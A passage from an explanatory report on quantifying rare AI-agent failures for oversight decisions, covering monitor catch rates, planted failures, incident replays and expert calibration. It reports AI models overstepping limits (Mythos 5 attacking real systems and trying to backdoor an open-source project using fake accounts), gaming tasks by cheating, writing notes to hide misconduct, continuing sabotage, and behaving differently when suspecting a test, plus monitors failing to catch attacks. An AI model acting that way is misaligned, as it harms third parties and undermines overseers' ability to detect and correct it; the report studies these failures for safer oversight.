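So far the calculations have assumed that staff would have noticed every failure. If they notice a failure with probability s, a quarter looks clean when there was no failure or when there was one and they missed it:

P(a quarter looks clean) = (1 − p) + p × (1 − s) = 1 − s × p

If monitoring catches a failure with probability s, the likelihood of n quarters that all look clean is (1 − s × p)^n. The rule of three now limits s × p to 0.0295. Under routine monitoring s is 0.3, so the upper bound on p is 0.0295 / 0.3, or about 0.098. The mean from the uniform prior rises from 0.0098 to about 0.033, which changes the head's choice from full review to holding back. The conservative bound rises only from 0.0012 to 0.0016, because it depends less on the record and more on the expert's confidence.

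Using the catch probability for s assumes that staff never find out later about failures they miss. That may be true of a quiet leak, but if the agent deleted the whole database, someone would notice the next morning, and s would be close to 1. The company may therefore need a separate s for each kind of failure.

A longer record cannot separate the failure probability p from s. With p at 0.01 and s at 0.3, the chance of a clean record is exactly the same as with p at 0.00375 and s at 0.8, over any number of quarters. The head has to measure s some other way, for instance by planting failures.

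The problem is worse if dangerous agents are better at hiding their failures. Suppose staff would notice only 5 per cent of failures by an agent with D, but 30 per cent of failures by any other agent. After 100 quarters in which staff notice no failures, the probability that the agent has D falls only from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If staff noticed 30 per cent of failures for both kinds of agent, it would fall to 0.1 per cent.

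People can see a language model fail and not recognise the failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment in which participants overlooked some of the models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. Using another model as the judge does not solve this, because model judges have biases too, including a preference for their own answers. If several judges share a bias, their agreement will not reveal it.

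### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these formulas assume independent trials, conditions like those of actual use, and a system that does not change.

Trials are often less independent than they look. Testers usually write prompts in families, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

Effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

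Here m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts in AdvBench are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1 per cent. If a tester makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, they count as one trial. The 25 copies of the database agent may also count as fewer than 25 separate agents if they all receive the same kinds of request. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases like these.

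A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one safe answer does not show that the model will always answer that prompt safely. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that failures occurred intermittently when testers repeated identical prompts, and that models with similar benchmark results differed substantially when prompts were repeated.

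The second assumption is that the test has the same mix of tasks as actual use. Zhao cites GPT-4o, which scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another, so its overall reliability depends heavily on how often users bring each kind of task. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers would type. But without an argument linking the test to actual use, a test without failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

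The third assumption fails most often for AI. Zhao lists the parts of a language-model service that can change its behaviour, including model weights, standing instructions, retrieved documents and filters. A developer may change any of these without telling the company. If the head treats an updated agent as the same agent, she ignores any effect of the update. If she treats it as entirely new, she can use only the record since the update, and four clean quarters give an upper bound of 0.53, which is too high to be useful.

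She can put a probability on the update being harmless. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that it did not change the failure probability, and uses the expert's original statement for the remaining 10 per cent. The conservative bound becomes 0.9 × 0.0012 + 0.1 × 0.051, or about 0.0062. The update therefore moves her from routine monitoring back to full review, despite the 100 clean quarters.

After an update that fixes a known failure, an assessor can restart the count from zero, or keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an argument by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that the second option is more conservative. Suppose the agent fails in its 50th quarter, the developer fixes it, and 100 clean quarters follow. With a uniform prior, restarting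 gives a mean failure probability of 0.0098 per quarter, and keeping the whole record gives 0.013. Neither figure allows for a fix that makes the agent worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and retraining a model can change far more than the behaviour it was meant to correct.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Even if every assumption holds, a clean record supports claims only in proportion to its length. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for some time without failure. For that observer, the chance that the system will run without failure for at least as long again is 50 per cent. With a uniform prior, the database agent's chance of another 100 clean quarters after its first 100 is 101/201, or about 50 per cent.

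Regulators often require very low failure rates. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. But an observer without prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours of testing without failure, more than 114,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion hours would also be free of failures.

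Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating the time to the first failure. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, a single test system would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 systems running side by side would run for 114 years on average before the first one failed.

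They also showed that combining several less reliable programs and testing each one separately does not avoid the problem. This works only if the programs fail independently, and showing that takes just as long. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as if they failed independently, yet 100 years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. The company would face the same difficulty in showing that two very good reviewers do not tend to miss the same failures.

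Prior knowledge reduces the amount of testing needed, but only to a limited extent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, start from 95 per cent confidence that a system has no critical faults, or very few. By conservative Bayesian inference, n hours without failure then make it likely that the system will run for about another 10n hours without failure. Predicting a billion failure-free hours would still require 100 million hours of failure-free testing.

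None of this sets a fixed limit for every system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and rejected the specific limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that others had attributed to them. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results could be trusted. An AI agent can run through a million simulated tasks quickly, so the same doubts apply to it.

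Researchers have since applied the argument to self-driving cars. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that showing very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, and use conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with what engineers already know. Machine learning makes this knowledge harder to get. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), it rules out most established ways of gaining assurance from a system's design, so the safety case depends more on operating records.

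In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a car's planned movement is safe. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Until it fails, a log that does not distinguish the two supports the same conclusions as one that does. After one failure, the conclusions can differ completely. If the log shows a missed danger, a pessimist could hold that an acceptable monitor would almost never miss one, and no number of later successes would restore the pessimist's confidence. Under the same method, a finite number of further successes would be enough if the log showed only "a failure". The less detailed log makes the monitor look better, so overseers should decide what details to record before the first failure.

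Kaur calculates how many prompts a language model must answer without harm before a given harm rate becomes ten times less plausible relative to half that rate. For a rate of 1 in 100, the number is 458, which some public benchmarks can supply. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it is about 46,000, but the largest of the eight benchmarks compared has 2,100 prompts.

Overseers can learn more from tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would give for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. An overseer needs to know both success rates to use such a result. Developers could estimate the rate for unsafe models by having the team attack a model known to be dangerous. Kaur finds that developers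 often build such models but almost never publish how often the attacks on them succeed.

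## What evidence can stand in for missing failures?

The head of operations can learn about failures without waiting for one. She can plant failures and count how many her staff catch, study near misses and frequent, less serious failures, or extrapolate from outputs the agent almost never produces. These methods inform different probabilities in her network, and their evidence all comes from conditions that differ from the agent's ordinary work.

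### Planting failures

Reviewers' performance on planted failures can help estimate the catch probability. Someone outside the review team inserts known harmful commands into the agent's work and counts how many the staff notice and stop. Suppose staff under routine monitoring catch 15 of 50. With a uniform prior, the catch probability then has a beta distribution with *a* = 16 and *b* = 36. Its mean is 0.31, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies between 0.19 and 0.44. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, routine monitoring is better than full review when it catches more than 40 per cent of failures. The chance that it does is about 8 per cent. Catching 150 of 500 would narrow the interval to between 0.26 and 0.34.

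Planting more invented cases will not show whether they resemble real ones. Invented cases are often too easy to catch. A bare command to delete every customer record is easy to spot, while a real one may come with a plausible explanation. In a 2026 incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a security exercise while reasoning that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Invented cases can also be too hard to catch. Their designer may know the reviewers' habits and target gaps that the agent would hit only by accident, or may leave out the failed attempts that often come before a real failure.

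A planted command also has to start where a real one would, in the agent's own output, so that the test covers the logging and sampling as well as the reviewers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth because it did not include a set of transcripts with internet access. Planting cases among the 141,000 would not have revealed this omission.

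Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe. Known incidents can test a search in the same way as planted ones, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time. These four were also probably easier to find than average, since someone had already found them and they all came from tests built by the same outside partner.

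The test should put overseers in the role they will have in practice. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared two roles for AI overseers in a simulated online shop's back office. In one, the overseer read a complete run that it knew had failed and proposed one replacement action. In the other, it watched a run unfold without knowing how it would end and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of five at live oversight. An audit of old logs may therefore give a poor estimate of the catch probability for full review, where staff approve commands in advance.

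Canale and Soulis also replayed each run from the same point with the agent's original action, and subtracted how often it then succeeded on its own. Without this step, an overseer gets credit for failures the agent would have corrected without help. Planted cases can also be recognizable from incidental features. In their mix of runs, one AI model had produced 18 of the 25 good runs and none of the 62 bad ones, so an overseer could in principle have told many of them apart by style.

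### Why people miss rare failures

In that test, 71 per cent of the runs were failures. People who expect frequent failures search differently from people who almost never see one. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

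Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect almost disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggested that many misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images resembling airport X-rays, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Experience does not remove the effect either. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added breast scans to the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers, compared with 12 per cent when half the scans in a session showed cancer.

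In the network, too, the probability that review catches a failure depends on the failure rate. Suppose full review caught 80 per cent of harmful commands in a test where half the commands were harmful. In the clinic, the miss rate rose from 12 to 30 per cent. If the network's miss rate rose by the same factor, from 20 to 50 per cent, full review would catch half of the harmful commands in real work. It would then be worthwhile only if routine monitoring caught less than about 10 per cent of failures.

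Making an agent safer also reduces uncaught failures by less than one might expect. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, cutting failures from one in ten cases to one in a hundred lowers uncaught failures from 1.6 per cent of cases to 0.3 per cent. This is about a fivefold reduction, whereas a fixed catch probability would have given a tenfold one.

The cleanest test plants cases as rarely as real failures occur, but that takes a long time. If one command in 10,000 is harmful, 50 planted cases would have to be spread over half a million commands. Airports instead project fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags throughout the working day. Screeners therefore see more targets, which probably helps them find real ones. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses afterwards. But the catch probability measured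 this way applies only while the planting continues.

These experiments all tested people looking at pictures, which is a different task from reading an agent's commands. An AI monitor that judges each log separately against a fixed threshold is not influenced by earlier uneventful logs, so the effect should not arise in the same way. The effect can still occur in the people who read the monitor's alerts if nearly all the alerts are false.

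### Error rates from other industries

Before the company has planted any errors, it can use a published estimate of how often reviewers miss them. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for nuclear power stations, suggests that someone checking another person's routine work misses an error with probability 0.1 if they use written materials and 0.2 if they do not. The second estimate matches the example's 0.8 catch probability for full review. But the handbook gives both estimates an uncertainty factor of five, so the 0.2 could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.

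The handbook also has formulas for a second checker who is not independent of the first. For what it calls high dependence, the second checker's probability of missing an error that the first one missed is halfway between the usual figure and certainty:

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = (1 + usual miss probability) / 2

If each checker usually misses 20 per cent of errors, this gives a 60 per cent chance that the second will miss an error the first has missed. Both would then miss 12 per cent of errors, compared with 4 per cent if they were independent.

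Borrowed rates apply best when the two tasks are similar. Someone checking a valve can see it and knows which position is correct, but a reviewer may have to work out what a command would do and rely on the agent's explanation of why it is needed. Even when the tasks are similar, the company should give a borrowed rate little weight once it has results from its own planted cases.

### Scoring near misses

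Near misses can help estimate the probability of failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored them at nuclear plants since 1979. Its analysts take the plant's risk model, mark whatever broke as failed, leave everything else at its usual probability of failing, and calculate the chance that the event would have led to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC estimated that this had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000.

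Adding up these conditional probabilities and dividing by the length of the record gives a failure rate, even when no core has been damaged. Suppose that in 100 quarters the database agent obtained permissions nobody meant to give it three times, and never used them. Experts judge that the probabilities of these events ending in a harmful command were 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02.

Failure probability per quarter = (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.02) / 100 = 0.0017

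This is just below the break-even point of 0.002, so routine monitoring would be enough. If the right value for the first event were 0.2, the result would be 0.0027 and the head should order full review. If staff notice only 30 per cent of near misses, the original figure rises to 0.0057. The sum also leaves out any route to failure that produces no near misses.

Incident reports cannot establish a failure rate without a count of how many times a failure could have occurred. When OpenAI published six cases of unintended behaviour by its models, it warned that they did not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

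### Replaying an incident

Researchers can more or less return an AI agent to the moment before a near miss and run it again, which they can't do with a nuclear plant after a pipe breaks. This lets them count how often a near miss goes further, instead of asking experts to estimate it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026. It had been testing models on a simulated corporate network, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. When Mythos 5 got stuck, it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. A bystander read the code and publicly warned about it, and the maintainer rejected it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, mostly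 from one agent, across 122 runs with two models. Runs are a better unit than actions here because one action led to another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent.

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the task just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, using a simulator in place of the internet. The model continued from a written summary of its earlier work, as agents often do on long tasks. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, each stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine settings. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the rate in that situation is very probably above 89 per cent. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced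 the count to three in 25, which is compatible with a rate between 4 and 30 per cent.

These rates depend on where the replay starts and what counts as continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic ran its own replays from a point it chose in the same transcript, and Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. All of these replays cover the same situation, however many are run.

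Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 simulated scenarios, each starting with a security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
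| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might well attack where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, which is more reassuring, but newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on its attack rate. If the three runs of each scenario always went the same way, there were effectively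 only 100 trials and the bound is 3 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret for another reason. In 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly concluded that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet. Still, a model's claim that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one. OpenAI has found models reasoning this way in 0.76 per cent of its real internal traffic, and Mythos 5 made the same claim about people who were real.

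For the database agent, a replay supplies only one factor:

P(failure) = P(the agent gets into such a situation) × P(it goes on to a harmful command, given the situation)

Suppose the company uses replays to estimate the second factor at 0.6. If the agent gets badly stuck with a harmful way out available in 1 of every 100 quarters, the probability of failure in a quarter is 0.006 and full review is best. If this happens in 1 of every 1,000 quarters, the probability is 0.0006 and routine monitoring is enough. The company can look for such situations in its logs, because an agent can get stuck many times without failing. It cannot use the 21 per cent from the UK AISI test as the first factor, because the company's agent has a different task and permissions.

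Testers can also write the beginning of a failure that has never occurred and measure whether a model continues it. UK AISI did this by giving Anthropic models a record of work in which sabotage of safety research had already begun. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that no model started sabotage unprompted, but an early version of Mythos continued it in 7 per cent of cases and the other three models in 0 to 4 per cent. The probability of the whole failure is the probability that a model starts sabotage multiplied by the probability that it then continues. These figures estimate the second probability, but nobody has observed the first to be above zero.

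### Frequent lesser failures

Some failures are common enough to count directly. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat, which it defines as exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored. In its December 2026 results, the rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

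Such rates depend on the scenarios as much as on the models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time in Gray Swan's test and 11 per cent in CheatBench, a similar test described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. An average of 0.8 per cent could come from an agent that cheats 20 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The company would then need to know how often its own work resembles that scenario.

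Gray Swan argues that cheating at low stakes points to larger problems at higher stakes, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Experiments give some support to the idea that the two have a common cause. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model to exploit loopholes in tasks with minor harms made it exploit them much more often in tasks with serious harms. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 also found that models that learn to cheat in training go on to worse misbehaviour, according to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*. Both results concern the effect of training on a single model, so they do not show that a model that cheats less than another is also less likely to do something severe.

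In at least one comparison, a lower rate of a lesser failure did not predict a lower rate of a more serious one. OpenAI monitored the summaries its models wrote to continue their work later, looking for instructions to themselves to hide mistakes or misconduct. It found such instructions in 2.15 per cent of the summaries monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27 per cent during GPT-6 Astra's, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. Yet Astra tried to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as Sol in the UK AISI scenarios. Astra's belief that its surroundings were fake may explain part of this difference.

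In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major industrial injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many companies took this to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. But the precautions that prevent falls do little to stop a tank from overfilling. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken declining personal injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

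In the network, cheating is best treated as evidence about whether the agent has the dangerous tendency D. Suppose the experts think that an agent with D would cheat at least once in Gray Swan's scenarios with probability 0.9, and an agent without D with probability 0.5. If the agent cheats, the probability of D rises from 0.02 to 0.035 and the probability of failure from 0.00249 to 0.0040, so full review remains the best choice. If it never cheats, the probability of failure falls to 0.0009, and routine monitoring is enough. The 0.9 and 0.5 are expert judgements. Replacing them with data would require measuring both kinds of failure in many AI models. Modellers who use benchmark scores as inputs to risk models need the same data.

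### Extrapolating to rare outputs

A model may give no harmful answers in 1,000 test prompts and still give some in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict these rare failures from each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. For one exact answer, they calculate this by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the successive pieces of text, so they can measure a chance of one in 100 million without sampling 100 million answers. For broader kinds of behaviour, they estimate it by sampling repeatedly.

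The forecast uses only the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Each probability p becomes a score:

Score = −ln(−ln p)

The highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the few highest scores and extend it to the much larger number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸. Moving from the top 1 per cent of prompts to the top 0.1 per cent then multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −8 to −6. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again.

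| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 |

The worst prompt in a million would therefore produce the harmful answer about three times in 1,000, even though the test contained no harmful answer and nothing close to one.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemistry and on choices that would increase a model's power, among other behaviours, and extrapolated to up to 1,000 times more prompts than they had used. In their tests of misuse, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good for so long an extrapolation, but the head's two break-even points are only a factor of ten apart. With that margin, a forecast of 0.005 could have a true value anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.05, a range that includes values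 favouring each of her three choices.

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier estimated something narrower, the probability that a model given artificial inputs would rank one particular piece of text as the most likely to come next. Their most accurate method searched for inputs that made that text likely, then corrected the estimate for the search. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied how a model's success grows with the number of attempts at the same problem. They found that the usual way of fitting a curve to a small number of attempts predicts poorly. They improved the predictions by modelling how difficulty varies between problems and sampling the hard ones more.

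Like the rule of three, these forecasts hold only if the test inputs come from the same mix as the real ones. If the company tested its agent on ordinary requests, the forecast covers the worst of many ordinary requests but not those an attacker writes to cause a failure. Long tasks are harder still to forecast, because the agent's earlier actions determine what it encounters later, which a list of separate prompts does not capture. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol addresses part of the problem by forecasting misaligned behaviour from a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. This brings the mix of tasks closer to real use, but past traffic contains few of the requests that people will make only once a more capable agent is available.

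## How accurate are expert probabilities?

The head can get some of the numbers in her network from planted failures and replays, but she depends on experts for the rest, including the 2 per cent chance that the agent has the dangerous tendency D. To judge how far to trust them, she can look at how accurate experts have been on questions whose answers later became known. Most of those questions were about ordinary quantities, and very few were about rare events.

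### Checking experts' ranges

The largest collection of expert answers checked against true values comes from Cooke's classical model, because every study that uses it includes seed questions. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies commissioned by clients since 2006. The 320 experts in these studies gave 5th and 95th percentiles for quantities from their own fields, so about nine in ten true values should have fallen between the two.

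Most experts' answers did not fit that pattern. If all 320 experts had been perfectly calibrated, about 16 would have had a calibration score below 0.05 by chance, but 227 did, and half scored below 0.005. An expert with ten seed questions typically scores that low when only about four of the ten true values fall inside the 90 per cent ranges, although medians that are nearly all too high or nearly all too low can also produce such a score.

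In 25 of the 33 studies, at least one expert had an acceptable score, and usually two or more did. These experts are hard to identify without seed questions. In the few studies where experts rated one another, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them worked about as well as weighting them equally.

### Giving better experts more weight

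Performance weights will look good on the seed questions that the analyst used to set them. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80 per cent of the seeds in each study and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000.

The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75 per cent as high. The classical model multiplies the two scores, so the gain in information outweighed the loss in calibration. That trade is reasonable for someone who needs a usable range for an ordinary quantity. The case for performance weights is weaker for an overseer of severe failures, who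 has more reason to worry about values outside the range.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, questioned the method in 2008. He held out one seed at a time in 14 studies and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. When the analyst removes a question that an expert got badly wrong, the expert's weight rises, and the analyst then scores the panel on that same question. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every way of dividing the seeds in 62 studies, and their results again favoured performance weights.

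Some of the differences between experts' scores persist, so good scores are not only luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) tested this by randomly reassigning each panel's answers to each question among that panel's members. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance would allow. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from people who practise the classical model, and all of it concerns questions that somebody could answer.

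IDEA usually averages the experts' low, middle and high values separately. In 18 of the same 33 studies, combinations made that way were calibrated badly enough to fail a standard statistical test. A company that uses IDEA should probably average the experts' full distributions instead.

### Predicted and observed human error

The catch probability depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. Engineers have tested predictions of human error against records and simulators. In the mid-1990s, Barry Kirwan gave 30 British assessors descriptions of 30 tasks whose error rates he knew. They used three methods, including the one in Swain and Guttmann's handbook. About 72 per cent of their estimates came within a factor of ten of the true rate, and 38 per cent within a factor of three. The estimates that missed were more often too high than too low.

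A factor of three is a large error for the head because her decision depends on a narrow margin. She assumes that full review misses 20 per cent of failures, and it is no longer worth its price if it misses more than 30 per cent.

In an international study at the Halden research reactor's simulator in Norway, 13 teams of analysts estimated how often crews would fail at particular steps in specific emergencies, and 14 crews then worked through the scenarios. In one scenario, crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator in time. One of the 14 crews failed in the simple version, and seven failed in a version with misleading indications. The analysts predicted fairly well which steps would be hard, but their probabilities for the same step often differed by a factor of ten or more, and many were too low for the hardest steps.

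In a later study with American crews, several teams applied the same method and still got different answers. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how analysts understand the situation, which is a reason to have the database agent's reviewers describe their work to the experts before anyone estimates a probability.

Simulators cannot test small probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails at a step, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent.

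### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is one of the few cases in which people estimated the probability of a rare disaster and the disaster then happened. After NASA lost the Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, reported agency staff's estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on one flight. Working engineers mostly put it near 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Reviewers for the US Air Force had earlier estimated the risk from the boosters alone at about 1 in 35, based on how often other solid-fuel rockets failed.

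Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. A loss after 24 successes is almost 800 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 100,000, so one accident was enough to discredit the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. But the same record is almost exactly as likely at 1 in 10 as at 1 in 100, so it could not show that the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right. When NASA recalculated the risk in 2011, using what it had learned in 30 years of flying, it got about 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. The agency lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

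Reviewers who based their estimates on the record of similar rockets came much closer to the Shuttle's observed failure rate than managers, who relied on their confidence in the Shuttle. But people study these estimates because the Shuttle failed. No commission investigates the estimates of a programme that had no accident, even if its managers also put the risk at 1 in 100,000. An overseer therefore can't conclude from this case that official estimates of rare disasters are usually a thousand times too low.

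### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. The four-month tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 included both short-term questions and questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, specialists did about as well as superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts).

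Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. On average, specialists gave a probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent, to four outcomes that occurred: high scores on three AI benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same rapid progress produced all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

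The institute's study of biological risk is closer to what an overseer needs, because participants estimated the probability of a rare catastrophe under stated conditions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' median estimates.

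| Condition | Probability of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

On these numbers, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. An analyst could put the table directly into a decision network, with AI capability and safeguards as the parent nodes of the epidemic node.

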